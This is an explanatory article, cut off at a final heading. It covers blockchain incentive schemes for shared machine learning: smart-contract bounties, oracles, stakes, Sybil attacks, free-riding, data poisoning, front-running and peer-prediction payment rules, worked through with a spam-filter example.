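# Blockchain incentive schemes for shared machine learning and the security assumptions behind them

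## How a contract can pay for data and training

Blockchain incentive schemes for machine learning pay people who help build a shared model. Participants may supply labelled examples, changes to the model's parameters or computing time, and a program on a blockchain holds the money and pays it out by published rules. The appeal is that strangers can work together without a company that owns the model and keeps the accounts. Harris and Waggoner (2019), in *Decentralized & Collaborative AI on Blockchain*, objected that the largest datasets are proprietary and that firms charge for each prediction. They proposed putting a small model on a public blockchain, where anyone could use it for free and anyone could add data. Later projects extended the idea to training language models over the internet, and one network, Bittensor, pays participants according to scores from other participants.

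The difficulty in all of these schemes is that a contract can transfer money reliably but cannot check on its own whether the data or training it pays for is any good.

### A spam filter with a pot of money

Suppose a sponsor wants a public spam filter and offers 10 ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, to people who improve it. Contributors send in messages, each labeled "spam" or "not spam".

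A blockchain is a record of transactions of which many independent computers each keep a copy. They extend it in batches called blocks, and every block carries a fingerprint of the one before, so nobody can quietly alter an old entry. On Ethereum the computers that propose and confirm blocks are called validators, and their owners must lock up ether to take part. (On Bittensor a "validator" is something else: a participant who scores other people's work.)

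A smart contract is a program stored on the blockchain. Every computer in the network runs it on the same inputs and must get the same result. The sponsor publishes a contract and sends it the 10 ether, and the code then determines who gets paid. The contract can also contain the model. Harris and Waggoner put a perceptron, a very simple classifier, on Ethereum. It has one number, or weight, for each of 100 common words, and it classifies a text by adding up the weights of the words in it. When a new example's label differs from the perceptron's answer, the contract adjusts the weights. Their texts were film reviews, but a spam filter would work the same way.

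Ethereum charges for each operation in units called gas. *Gas and fees*, a page of Ethereum's developer documentation, lists 21,000 gas for a plain transfer of ether, 22,100 for writing one number to a new storage slot, and 3 for writing a temporary working value. The sender pays a price per unit of gas used, which is the sum of a base fee and a tip. Prices are in gwei, billionths of an ether, so a transfer with a base fee of 10 gwei and a tip of 2 costs 21,000 × 12 = 252,000 gwei, or 0.000252 ether.

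In Harris and Waggoner's test, adding a 15-word review took 177,693 gas if the model already predicted its label correctly and 249,037 if the weights had to change. The second case cost 26 cents in May 2019. It would cost about 29 cents at April 2026's average gas price of 0.5 gwei and the ether price of $2,350 that *Building on Ethereum in 2026* (2026) uses in its examples. The cost is similar because the gas price in ether fell to an eighth of its 2019 level while the price of ether rose about ninefold.

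Storing data on-chain is affordable for short texts but too expensive for anything large. Harris and Waggoner cite an estimate of 275 ether, then about $65,000, for uploading MNIST, a small standard collection of handwritten digits. Most schemes therefore keep the model and the data off-chain, on ordinary computers, and use the contract only for fingerprints, scores and payments.

The contract also needs a way to penalize people who send bad data. It cannot take money from their accounts afterward, so it requires a deposit, called a stake, up front. Each contributor to the spam filter might lock up 0.01 ether with every message and get it back only if the label turns out to be good. In many schemes a stake also gives its owner voting weight.

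The last tool, commit-reveal, lets someone fix a secret now and show it later by publishing a cryptographic hash of the file first and the file afterwards. A hash is a short fingerprint that anyone can compute from the file. Nobody can work back from it to the file, and any change to the file gives a different hash. In Harris and Waggoner's design, the sponsor splits a secret test set into 100 parts and publishes a hash of each. The contract picks ten parts at random, which the sponsor must open at once, and the other 90 stay closed until contributions end. This prevents contributors from tuning their data to the whole test and the sponsor from swapping the test unnoticed. Contributors can also use commit-reveal to stop others copying their labels. Because someone could hash "spam" and "not spam" and compare the results with the published hash, contributors mix a random number into the hash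 and publish that number too at the reveal.

### Why the contract needs a judge

Suppose a contributor submits the message "You have won a prize, click here" with the label "not spam". The contract can check that the sender signed the transaction, that the deposit arrived and that the label is one of the two permitted values. The submission passes all three checks even though the label is wrong.

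Letting the contract look up the answer would not help. Every computer in the network has to repeat the contract's calculation and reach the same result, but a website may give them different answers. *Oracles*, another page of the Ethereum documentation, describes one node arriving at 3 and another at 7, after which the network can no longer agree on its own records. Contracts therefore use only what is already on the chain, and somebody has to put outside facts there. Any channel that does so is called an oracle, and the difficulty of trusting it is called the oracle problem.

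Caldarelli (2025) explains in *Can Artificial Intelligence solve the blockchain oracle problem?* that a cryptographic proof can establish that nobody altered a piece of data on its way to the chain, but not that the data was true to begin with. For example, a university's signature on a digital diploma shows who vouched for it, but readers believe the contents because they trust the university. Caldarelli argues that using an AI system to check the data doesn't remove the problem, because the system's judgment depends on inputs that the chain also cannot verify.

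According to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), attackers took more than $400 million from financial contracts in 2022 through 41 oracle manipulations. Most of those contracts needed data such as a market price, which several reporters can look up. Spam labels are harder to verify because no feed of correct labels exists, and people will disagree about some messages, such as a newsletter that the recipient signed up for and forgot.

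So every scheme appoints a judge, someone or something that decides whether a contribution was good. There are five main kinds:

- A sponsor's test set: the sponsor holds back a set of labelled messages, and the contract pays contributors according to how much their data improves the filter's results on it.
- The current model: after a waiting period the contract runs the filter on the contributed message and returns the deposit if the filter's answer matches the label.
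- Other participants: several people label the same message, and each earns more when their report agrees with, or helps to predict, the reports of the rest.
- Staked validators: a group with money locked in the system scores the contributions, and the contract combines the scores, usually giving more weight to larger stakes.
- A proof of computation: the contributor supplies evidence, which others can check, of having run the agreed training program on the agreed inputs.

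All of these schemes still require trust. A contract that runs the filter itself needs no outside verdict, but it depends on the earlier contributors who shaped the filter's weights. A proof of computation can show that someone trained on the prize message, but not that the message's label was right. In many research designs, the judge is a trusted party. *Tokenized Reward Systems for Federated Learning* (Sendros, Pavlidis and colleagues, 2026), for instance, assumes an honest coordinator who calculates everyone's quality score off-chain and then triggers the contract's payment. The contract applies its formula exactly, but it relies on the coordinator for the numbers.

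### Three ways to cheat

Accounts on a public blockchain are free to open, and a permissionless scheme admits anyone without approval, so one party can pose as many. This is called a Sybil attack. Suppose the spam filter's contract divides its 10 ether equally among accounts with an accepted label, and ten people take part, each earning 1 ether. If one of them opens ten more accounts and sends a label from each, that person holds 11 of the 20 accounts and collects 5.5 ether. Paying in proportion to stake removes the gain, because splitting a stake across accounts doesn't change its total payment, but it gives the richest participant the largest share. Where participants judge one another, the extra accounts can also vouch for their owner. *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks* (2026) notes that false identities can undermine defences that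 rely on participants being independent.

Free-riding means collecting the pay without doing the work. Participants paid for labels can copy someone else's or send only messages that the filter already classifies correctly. In federated learning, participants keep their data at home, train a copy of the model on it and send back only the changes, which a server averages. This would suit a spam filter, since few people want to publish their mail, but it also means that nobody else sees the data. *Incentive-Based Federated Learning* (Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya, 2025) describes participants who return the model exactly as they received it, add a little noise to disguise this, or subtract one round's model from the next and submit the difference as their own work. Judges can free-ride too. According to the *Oracles* page, staking does not stop reporters from copying each other or following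 the majority without checking.

Data poisoning means contributing data or updates meant to harm the model. It takes two forms, which call for different defences. The crude form lowers the model's accuracy, which a decent test set will reveal. For example, a spammer might train a spam filter on thousands of prize messages labelled "not spam". The other form plants a hidden behaviour, or backdoor. The spammer might teach the filter to pass any message containing the words "cobalt heron" without changing how it treats other messages. If the sponsor's 10,000 test messages never contain that phrase, the filter's score does not change, and the contract may even pay the spammer if their other contributions were useful.

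A free-rider wants the money, so a large enough chance of losing a deposit should deter them. A poisoner may treat the deposit as the price of the attack. Harris and Waggoner accept that "a wealthy and determined agent" can corrupt a model, and they propose making this expensive and letting users go back to an earlier version. *SENTINEL* (2026), which deals with training spread over many strangers' machines, lists another motive, disruption, where the attacker only wants to stop the run.

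### What a scheme takes for granted about the chain

Analyses of these schemes mostly treat the blockchain itself as perfect. That amounts to five assumptions, and each holds to a different degree.

*Transactions are final.* Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds and ordinarily makes it final after about 13 minutes. Until then, the block can still change. According to Edgington, writing for the Ethereum Foundation, the chain has a single final history if attackers hold less than a third of the staked ether. If they hold more and finalise two conflicting histories, they lose at least a third of all the ether staked. In November 2026, Maldonado reported in *THORChain reabre 10 de 13 cadenas tras el bug de reembolso* that a one-block reorganisation of Ethereum had led THORChain, a service for swapping coins between blockchains, to pay the same deposit twice. A contract that takes deposits and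 pays rewards on the same chain is fairly safe, since a reorganisation would remove both. The risk is to schemes that judge work or make payments off that chain and act on a block before it is final.

*Nobody controls the order of transactions.* This assumption is the weakest of the five. Tips buy priority within a block, so somebody who sees a good contribution in the queue can copy it and pay to go first. Commit-reveal prevents this, but it does not help a contributor whose reveal never gets in before the deadline. *Building on Ethereum in 2026* acknowledges that the network has few ways to force in a transaction that a block's producer ignores. A planned upgrade would address this.

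A contract that pays for data and training relies on fees staying affordable. The base fee rises by 12.5% after each full block, so six full blocks in a row double it in a little over a minute. At 30 gwei, a price that developers not long ago considered normal, the 29-cent contribution above would cost more than $17. The gas schedule can also change. EconoTimes' *Ethereum Gas Proposals Could Affect About 200 Contract Categories* (2026) reported that the reviewers whom the Ethereum Foundation asked to examine two proposed changes worried most about higher costs.

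Everything in the contract is public, so any contributor can recompute the payments. Attackers can also see every score and every past submission. Harris and Waggoner advise using their framework only for data that is safe to publish.

A smart contract's code may be "unmodifiable", as Microsoft Research put it when announcing the 2019 framework, but the blockchain beneath it depends on the people who run it. On August 30, 2026, an attacker drained a lending service on Cronos, a blockchain launched by the exchange Crypto.com. The validators then discarded about 11,000 blocks, nearly two hours of everyone's transactions, as Daodu (2026) recounts in *Crypto.com's Blockchain Rewound Two Hours to Undo a $74 Million Exploit*. If the spam filter had been running on Cronos, its contributors would have lost two hours of labels and pay through no fault of the contract. According to White, in *Crypto.com-affiliated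 Cronos blockchain halted after Tectonic theft*, halting the chain was fairly easy because it has few validators and Crypto.com controls many of them. The same month, another network, Harmony, announced a rollback after someone forged trillions of its tokens, as Faridi (2026) reported in *Harmony Protocol Plans Network Rollback After Token Forgery Exploit*. Edgington observes that Ethereum's users have never rewritten its history, though that doesn't guarantee they never will.

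### What different kinds of evidence can show

The evidence for claims about these schemes varies widely in strength. A mathematical proof establishes only what follows from its assumptions. For example, it can show that a contributor who acts alone and cares only about money earns the most by submitting honest data, but that result doesn't cover contributors who collude or have other goals.

A simulation tests a scheme only against the attacks its programmer thought of. Sendros and colleagues trained a small digit classifier with 30 simulated participants for 20 rounds, repeated with three random seeds, and had some participants send zeros or noise. Real attackers can keep looking until they find an attack that works. In a laboratory attack, researchers do this search themselves against a working system. A successful attack proves that the system has a hole, but researchers may also miss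 one.

Live runs involve strangers and real money, which tests on a developer's own machine cannot. *MAGNET* (2026), which describes a training network, reports that the network's reward code has passed its unit tests but has not yet faced adversarial participants on a public network. Even a successful live run gives little evidence of whether undetected cheating took place. Public blockchain records show exactly which accounts earned what, but not how many people control them. Case reports show that a particular failure can happen, but not how often, and they frequently come from someone with a token to sell or a grievance.

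## Theory: payment against a sponsor's test set

The best-known contest scored on hidden test data is the Netflix Prize. In 2006 Netflix offered $1,000,000 to the first team whose predictions of film ratings beat a baseline by 10%. In *A Collaborative Mechanism for Crowdsourcing Prediction Problems*, Abernethy and Frongillo (2011) objected that a 9.9% improvement and second place both earned nothing, and that a 20% improvement earned no more than a 10% one. Teams also had an incentive to hide their methods from one another.

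They proposed paying for each step instead. The sponsor posts a starting model, and anyone may replace the current model w with another, w′. After the contest closes, the sponsor reveals the test data, and whoever made the change earns

L(w) − L(w′)

where L, the loss, measures how wrong a model is on the test data. Lowering the spam filter's loss from 0.60 to 0.45 earns 0.15, multiplied by whatever sum the sponsor attaches to one unit of loss. Raising it by 0.05 costs the contributor 0.05 on the same scale. The rule comes from prediction markets, where traders move a published probability and profit if they moved it towards what then happened. Gauntlet, a scoring system for live training runs on Bittensor, also rates updates by how far they reduce the loss.

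This rewards good work. Given their beliefs about the test data, a contributor expects to earn E[L(w)] − E[L(w′)]. Earlier contributors have already fixed w, so the contributor earns the most by choosing the w′ with the lowest expected loss, which is also what the sponsor wants. The argument applies to a contributor who maximizes expected earnings and considers one change at a time. Contributors must also pay when they make the model worse, so Abernethy and Frongillo require a deposit that covers the largest possible loss.

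The sponsor's bill is easy to work out, because neighbouring terms cancel. For three changes:

(L₀ − L₁) + (L₁ − L₂) + (L₂ − L₃) = L₀ − L₃

A sum that collapses like this is called telescoping. The sponsor pays for the total improvement and can scale the payments so that the largest possible bill equals the budget. If the crowd makes the model worse, the crowd pays the sponsor.

Most people with a few labelled messages don't know how to choose a better w′. *A Market Framework for Eliciting Private Data* (Waggoner, Frongillo and Abernethy, 2015) lets them sell the messages directly. The market works out the small change that a standard learning algorithm would make in response to a message, and enters that change as the seller's bet. If the change is small enough and the message is a genuine, fresh sample, the seller makes a profit on average. This isn't guaranteed for a message that the model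 has already learned from.

They also added noise to the published model so that nobody could work out any one seller's data from it. Cummings, Pennock and Wortman Vaughan (2016), in *The Possibilities and Limitations of Private Prediction Markets*, showed that, under general conditions, markets of this type cannot both limit the sponsor's loss and keep strong privacy as trades accumulate. *Bounded-Loss Private Prediction Markets* (2017) gives a design that achieves both and extends it to buying data. These designs are hard to move to a smart contract because the noise protects sellers only while it stays secret, and a public contract cannot hide it.

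### Two contracts

*Trustless Machine Learning Contracts* (Kurtulmus and Daniel, 2018) described DanKu, the first attempt to put such a contest on Ethereum. DanKu offers a prize for a finished model. The organiser deposits a reward, splits the dataset into small groups and publishes a hash of each. The contract picks 80% of the groups at random as training data. The organiser reveals those, and competitors train on their own machines and submit their models' weights. When submissions close, the organiser reveals the remaining groups, and the contract runs the submitted models on them and pays whoever submitted the best one.

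DanKu settles the contest without a referee, but it brings back the winner-take-all prize. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (Zanolini and Le, 2026) gives an example with a $1,000 prize. Carol raises a public score from 0 to 4, and Alice raises it to 14. A copier then improves Alice's entry by 0.01 and takes the whole prize. If the sponsor pays $100 per point instead, the copier earns $1 and Alice keeps her $1,000. Prizes for second and third place don't solve the problem, because one person can enter twice. Zanolini and Le replayed part of a real contest on speeding up a defence against quantum attacks, and found that one solver could have taken $9,600 instead of $6,000 by submitting under two names.

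Harris and Waggoner's bounty contract pays for each step, as Abernethy and Frongillo proposed. It works as follows:

1. The sponsor deposits a bounty of B units of currency, chooses a loss function, which the contract limits to values between 0 and 1, and uploads the 100 test-set hashes described earlier.
2. The sponsor opens the ten parts that the contract picks. If the sponsor doesn't, the contest ends and the bounty stays stuck in the contract.
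3. Until the contest closes, each contributor sends an update with a stake of 1 unit. The contract applies it to the public model, which moves from h₀ to h₁, h₂ and so on.
4. The sponsor opens the other 90 parts.
5. The contract pays each contributor L(previous model) − L(new model), and repeats this B times. Anyone whose balance falls below 1 unit drops out, and the contract then measures the next contributor against the last one still in.
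6. Contributors collect their balances. Whatever remains of the bounty stays in the contract for good. Harris and Waggoner call this burning.

The repetition keeps the stakes small. Abernethy and Frongillo's rule at full scale would require each contributor to stake as much as the whole bounty, while here each stakes 1/B of it. The spam filter has a bounty of 10 ether and a stake of 0.1 ether, so B is 100.

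Suppose three people contribute, and the loss goes from 0.60 to 0.45, then up to 0.50, then down to 0.30. The second contributor loses 0.05 in the first round, has only 0.95 left and drops out. From the second round on, the contract measures the third contributor against the first, which gives 0.45 − 0.30 = 0.15.

| Contributor | Loss after the update | Round 1 | Each later round | Final balance, including the stake |
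|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.45 | +0.15 | +0.15 | 16.00 |
| Second | 0.50 | −0.05 | out | 0.95 |
| Third | 0.30 | +0.20 | +0.15 | 16.05 |

Every round pays out 0.30 units in total, so 100 rounds pay 30 units, or 0.30 × B. The other 70 units (7 ether) stay locked.

Harris and Waggoner give the general total as B × [L(h₀) − L(h_T)], where h_T is the final model. This formula holds in the example but fails if the last contributor drops out. If the contest had closed after the second update, the formula would give 10 units, but the contract would pay 0.10 in the first round and 0.15 in each of the other 99, for a total of 14.95. The bounty would still cover this because no round can pay out more than 1 unit.

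### What splitting an update earns

A contributor who opens extra accounts gains nothing in any single round. Suppose the third contributor reaches 0.30 in three smaller steps under three names, with losses of 0.42 and 0.36 on the way. The first round pays 0.08 + 0.06 + 0.06 = 0.20, the same as for a single step, because the intermediate losses cancel however the improvement is divided. Zanolini and Le proved a converse for exact scores. If a payment rule depends only on a step's starting and finishing scores and resists both splitting and merging, it must pay the difference between two points on a fixed price curve.

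The repeated rounds weaken this protection, because a bad update drops out early while a good one is rewarded B times. Suppose the first and second contributors in the example are the same person, with one batch of good data and one of bad. If they send both batches as a single update, the loss goes from 0.60 to 0.50 and they earn 10 units. If they send them separately, they earn 15 units on the good batch and lose 0.05 on the bad one, for a total of 14.95. The difference comes out of the third contributor's pay, which falls from 20 units to 15.05. Splitting the batches works even if the person doesn't know which one is bad.

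The same imbalance rewards guessing. An update that is equally likely to lower or raise the loss by 0.05 earns nothing on average under Abernethy and Frongillo's rule. Under the repeated rule it earns 5 units if it helps and loses 0.05 if it hurts, an average profit of almost 2.5 units, as long as the neighbouring contributors stay in. Abernethy and Frongillo's proof therefore doesn't cover this contract. Harris and Waggoner offered no proof of their own, but wrote that they believed the incentives to be strongly aligned and left further analysis to future work.

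A Python version of the contract, published by Harris (2019) in *[simulation] Implement Prediction Market IM (#5)*, is stricter because it keeps the worst contributor in until their whole stake is gone, if enough rounds remain. The coin-flip update then loses 1 unit instead of 0.05, but it still earns 2 units on average. The accompanying test alternates an honest contributor with a dishonest one who reverses every label, and checks that the dishonest one loses all deposits. It does not include contributors who guess.

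Zanolini and Le reached a similar result for contests with noisy scores. A rule that never takes money back either pays nobody or pays something, on average, for a change that does nothing. In their own training runs, a check that compared one run of each version accepted a renamed variable as an improvement 8 times out of 20. They propose charging a fee for every submission, at least as large as the expected payout from luck. The fee removes the expected profit only if the people running the checks are honest and the noise stays below a limit fixed in advance, and nothing enforces that limit. The fee also doesn't cap the total cost, and the pot ended below zero in 35–42% of their simulated contests.

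Paying by steps also ignores how contributions depend on each other. The third contributor's 0.15 in the later rounds comes partly from repairing the second one's damage. Harris noticed this while writing the simulation and made it retrain the model from the beginning whenever a contributor dropped out, without that contributor's data. The opposite case, in which someone adds data that may help little until a later contributor builds on it and collects the gain, is harder. Zanolini and Le considered letting people credit earlier work. They proved that if a rule can't distinguish honest credit from credit given to one's own second account, and it neither rewards fake credit nor punishes honesty, the most it can pay for credit is the cost of lying.

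### Why the sponsor loses the bounty

If the leftover money went back to the sponsor, the sponsor would get the most back by choosing a test set on which nobody's data helped. Burning it removes that motive, since the sponsor loses the 10 ether in any case. Harris and Waggoner rejected giving the leftover money to a charity chosen in advance, because the sponsor could have an interest in the charity.

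Burning doesn't stop a sponsor from entering the contest under another name. A sponsor with a deliberately mislabelled test set could send updates that match the wrong labels, win back most of the bounty and take honest contributors' stakes as well. Contributors can protect themselves by checking the ten opened parts and staying away if they find wrong labels. The contract can't detect wrong labels, and a sponsor who mislabels only some of the parts may go undetected. If 20 of the 100 parts are bad, there is a 9.5% chance that none of them is among the ten opened.

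A sponsor with an honest test set can also take part as a contributor. Harris and Waggoner mention in a footnote that the sponsor could recover part of the bounty by training on the ten opened parts, and consider this harmless to the final model. But the sponsor also has the other 90 parts, which decide the payments. By training on those, it can enter first and take most of the available improvement, leaving honest contributors little to earn. The fall in loss on those examples will then probably overstate how much better the filter has become on new mail.

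### Random draws that somebody can repeat

The 9.5% figure assumes a single fair draw. DanKu took its randomness from the hashes of recent blocks, so an organiser could wait for a block that gave a favourable result. Kurtulmus and Daniel therefore limited the organiser to five blocks. By their calculation, an organiser who wants one particular split has an 11% chance of getting it with 10 groups of data and a 0.1% chance with 20.

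More groups help less when many different draws suit the sponsor. With 20 bad parts out of 100, five tries raise the chance of hiding them all from 9.5% to 39%. Harris's simulation has a simpler gap. A sponsor who dislikes the draw can add another hash and get a new one, because the simulation accepts hashes in several batches, draws again after each, and checks only that the batch contains at least one hash. It also opens a single part instead of ten.

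Contributors can do the same when the test depends on what they submit. In ECDSA.Fail, an open contest to improve a circuit, the test inputs come from a hash of the submitted circuit, and contestants may change a number that alters the hash but not the circuit. Zanolini and Le report that 19 of 400 accepted entries only redrew the test inputs. They recommend drawing the inputs after submission, from randomness that the contestant can't influence.

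### Copying a contribution before it arrives

Abernethy and Frongillo's model assumes that contributions arrive one at a time, in an order nobody manipulates. On Ethereum, a copier can go first by offering a higher tip, which is called front-running. Suppose the first contributor's batch, worth 15 units, is waiting in the queue, and a copier gets ahead of it by sending the same batch with a higher tip. By the time the original is processed, the filter has probably learned most of what it can from that data, and the person who collected it earns close to nothing. The copier risks a stake and pays a small fee.

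DanKu's protection makes this worse. Kurtulmus and Daniel worried that people would resubmit someone else's model with tiny changes, so if two identical models tie for the best score, the contract pays whoever submitted first. This protects against a copier who submits later, but it rewards a front-runner, whose copy arrives first. Zanolini and Le's rule doesn't prevent this either, because it guarantees that contributors keep what they earned only once the contest has accepted their step, and a front-runner acts before then.

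Commit-reveal closes the gap if the hash covers the contributor's address as well as the data, because a copier who submits the revealed data from another account can't match the hash. However, the model can't learn from a batch until its contributor reveals it. Contributors therefore have to send data without knowing what others have already supplied, whereas the proof assumes that they can see the current model. In a comment in the simulation's code, Harris considered storing only hashes and called it "not in the spirit of the prediction market", because the current state should be public. A sponsor can shorten the wait by running the contest in short stages, but this tightens the deadline for each reveal.

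### A sponsor who never opens the test set

Harris and Waggoner have the contract abort if the last 90 parts don't match their hashes, but they don't describe what happens to the stakes. In Harris's simulation, nobody can withdraw anything until the contract has calculated the rewards. It can't begin calculating them until the sponsor has opened every part, and the sponsor has no deadline for doing so. If the sponsor disappears, the three stakes in the example stay locked, along with the 30 units the contributors have earned.

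Burning makes the sponsor more likely to leave the test set unopened, because it has already lost the bounty and the improved model is public. Opening the test set brings no money and costs gas. A dishonest sponsor could even ask the contributors to pay for opening it.

DanKu does have a deadline, and if the organiser misses it, competitors can have their models scored on the training data instead. Kurtulmus and Daniel describe this as a last resort, and it favours models that have memorised the training examples. A better remedy would be a second deposit from the sponsor, which the contract returns when the last part is open and otherwise shares among the contributors, together with their stakes. *AuditFL* (Balla and Lalis, 2026) applies this idea to contributors, who pay a deposit to reserve a place in a training round and forfeit the deposit if they fail to publish an update.

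### The cost of measuring the loss

To pay three contributors, the contract needs the loss of four models on the whole hidden test set. With 1,000 contributors and 9,000 hidden messages of 15 words each, it would need about nine million predictions. At 3 gas per addition, the additions alone would cost about 405 million gas, or $480 at April 2026 prices. The real cost, which includes reading the weights and messages, would be many times higher, and retraining after each dropout multiplies it again. Harris wrote next to the evaluation step in the simulation that it "likely won't work in Ethereum". The B rounds are a smaller problem, because all the rounds between two dropouts pay the same amounts and one multiplication can replace them.

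Kurtulmus and Daniel ran into the limit on gas per block, then about 8 million. Their first version scored every submission in one call, so a contest with many entries might never have finished. They changed it so that competitors trigger the scoring of their own models one at a time. Ethereum also has no decimal numbers, which pushed them towards very simple networks.

Storing data on Ethereum is expensive, but less so than the estimate of 275 ether for MNIST, which Harris and Waggoner repeated. That estimate comes from a test contract that used 6,068,352 gas to store one kilobyte because it wrote one byte at a time and was charged for each 32-byte slot 32 times. *Proof-of-Useful-Work as Dual-Purpose Mechanism for Blockchain and AI* (2019) puts the cost at 625,000 gas per kilobyte. At the current 22,100 gas per slot and April 2026 prices, storing MNIST would cost about 4 ether, or $9,400.

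The practical solution is to calculate the scores off-chain. Balla and Lalis tested their contract on a local copy of Ethereum with up to 200 participants training a digit classifier for 12 rounds. A coordinator scored the updates, and the contract handled deposits, fingerprints and payments. The largest run used 829.7 million gas, which would cost about $975 at April 2026 prices, or 41 cents per participant per round. As in Sendros and colleagues' design, the contract relies on the coordinator for the scores. If the test data is public, anyone can recalculate the scores and expose a false one, but that alone doesn't return the money.

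Scoring rules do run on-chain when the contribution is a forecast instead of a model. *Foresight Arena* (2026) collects probabilities from AI forecasters by commit-reveal, and its contract scores them once an outside source reports the outcome. In Delphi (Gensyn, 2025), people trade on which of several models will win a competition. Delphi pays the traders but not the people who built the models.

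*Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) removes the sponsor's test set. Traders bet on which model is better and can also submit questions with answers. Once enough questions have come in, the market scores each model on them and draws the winner at random, with better odds for the higher-scoring model. The randomness limits how much any one trader can shift the result by withholding questions. Hossain and colleagues proved that reporting honestly and submitting everything is always close to the best strategy. The proof assumes that traders may withhold questions but cannot invent false answers. A language model checks the answers, and traders who disagree with its verdict can put up a stake to dispute it. Hossain and colleagues considered having traders check one another's answers instead, but found that the usual guarantees for such schemes do not hold when the checkers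 also have money on the outcome.

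## Theory: judgement by peers and payment to false identities

A sponsor without labelled test messages can't measure whether a new batch of labels improves the spam filter, but it can give the same message to several people and compare their answers. Economists call this peer prediction, and it bases each person's pay on how their report relates to other people's. Most of the theorems behind it assume that every account belongs to a different person who acts alone, and on a public blockchain nobody can check that.

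### Two labellers and no answer key

Suppose Ann and Ben label the same message. Half of all messages are spam, and Ann and Ben each judge a message correctly 80% of the time, independently of each other. The contract pays each of them 1 unit if their labels match and nothing if they differ.

If the message looks like spam to Ann, the chance that it also looks like spam to Ben is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If Ben reports honestly, Ann expects 0.68 units for reporting "spam" and 0.32 for reporting "not spam", so honesty is her best choice. The same holds for Ben if Ann is honest. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing their behaviour alone.

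Ann and Ben could also write "spam" on every message without reading any. Their labels would always match, so each would earn the full 1 unit, and either would earn less by switching alone. This is also an equilibrium, and it pays more than honesty. *Inference Aided Reinforcement Learning for Incentive Mechanism Design in Crowdsourcing* (2018) calls it the uninformative equilibrium and proposes paying nothing when all the answers look the same.

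Simple matching also fails when one label is rare. If only 10% of messages are spam, a message that looks like spam to Ann is probably a false alarm. Ben has only a 38% chance of calling it spam, so she does better by reporting "not spam". The contract can fix this by paying more for a match on the rarer label. Honest labellers would write "spam" 26% of the time, so a match on "spam" could pay 1/0.26 = 3.85 units and a match on "not spam" 1/0.74 = 1.35. Honest reporting is then again the best response to an honest partner, and earns an average of 1.17 units per message. But if both labellers always write "spam", each now earns 3.85. The contract also has to know in advance how common each label is. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) lists both problems as limitations of the original peer-prediction method.

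A better rule uses many messages. It pays 1 unit if Ann and Ben agree on the same message, and takes 1 unit away if Ann's label for one message matches Ben's label for a different one. In the half-spam example, honest labellers agree on 68% of shared messages and on 50% of unrelated pairs, so they earn 0.18 on average. People who always write "spam" earn 1 − 1 = 0. *Incentives for Federated Learning* (2020) applies peer prediction to federated learning, where participants submit trained models instead of labels. *Democratizing Federated Learning with Blockchain and Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2026) combines the many-task version with a blockchain.

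Ann and Ben can still earn the same 0.18 if they both swap the two labels, writing "spam" for every message that looks genuine and vice versa. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* proves that, for a large class of payment rules that don't use the prior, at least one such relabelling always pays as much as honesty or more.

People also may not choose honesty even when it is an equilibrium. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) describes a laboratory experiment in which participants told the truth more often for a fixed fee than for peer-prediction payments. However, the task took almost no effort, and the organisers hadn't told participants that honesty was an equilibrium, so peer prediction might work better for paid labelling.

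### How much collusion the proofs allow

The basic proofs cover only one person changing behaviour alone, not groups. *Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size* (2025) shows that honest reporting in peer prediction survives colluding groups up to a certain size and fails above it. Suppose the half-spam example has 101 labellers, with simple matching against a randomly chosen other person. If 38 of them agree to always write "spam", they match each other every time and match honest labellers half the time. Each then expects 0.5 + 0.5 × 37/100 = 0.685 units, slightly more than the 0.68 for honesty. A smaller group gains nothing from this plan.

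The calculation assumes that the members agree on a plan before they read the messages. If they can discuss the messages afterwards, *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (2014) proves that no payment rule can make honesty strictly the best choice. Suppose Ann learns that the other labellers will send exactly three "spam" reports. She then knows what the contract will pay for each of her two possible answers, and neither payment depends on what she saw. So no rule can make "spam" pay more when the message looked like spam to her and less when it didn't. Commit-reveal hides the labels only on the chain, so labellers can still share them privately.

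One person with ten accounts doesn't need the chat, because they can read each message once and send the same label from every account. If the other ten labellers are honest, each of the ten accounts earns an expected (9 × 1 + 10 × 0.68)/19 = 0.83 units, so the owner collects about 8.3 units for work that earns an honest person 0.68. Bittensor's validators can get agreement with even less work, by copying one another's scores. *It Takes Two* (2024) uses peer prediction to pay the people who check a blockchain's work. It proves a result about colluding groups, but only for groups that cannot create fake identities.

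### Buying data without a test set

*Truthful Data Acquisition via Peer Prediction* (Chen, Shen and Zheng, 2020) extended the method from single labels to whole datasets. The buyer has a fixed budget and pays each provider according to the mutual information between their data and everyone else's, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Tampering with a dataset can't, on average, increase its mutual information with other people's honest data, so honesty is an equilibrium.

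Suppose messages containing the word "prize" are either mostly spam or mostly genuine, and the buyer initially considers the two equally likely. The buyer uses each dataset separately to update the probability of each possibility. For each possibility, the buyer then multiplies the two updated probabilities, divides by the starting probability, and adds the results. If both datasets give the same possibility a probability of 90%, the total is (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1)/0.5 = 1.64. If they give opposite possibilities a probability of 90%, it is 0.36. The score is the logarithm of the total, which the buyer rescales so that the lowest possible score earns nothing and the highest earns an equal share of the budget.

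With two providers and a budget of 10 ether, each can earn up to 5. If the datasets are 90% reliable, an honest provider expects 4.1 ether and one who reverses all their labels expects 0.9. But somebody with no data can invent a balanced dataset that favours neither possibility. The total is then exactly 1, and they are guaranteed 3.4 ether.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that fake data earns money in their scheme because they wanted payments never to be negative, so that people would take part. They add that fake accounts make this worse. Their proofs assume that the buyer can verify everyone's identity, so that each provider submits one dataset and gets one payment.

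Honest providers can also be paid unfairly. Sim, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning*, point out that with only two providers, the rule may pay the same for a small, uninformative dataset as for a much better one. *A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing* (2025) instead proposes a rule that compares each submission statistically with everyone else's pooled data and pays more to people who submit more genuine data. This comparison is useful only if most of the pooled data is genuine.

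### Letting the last forecaster settle the question

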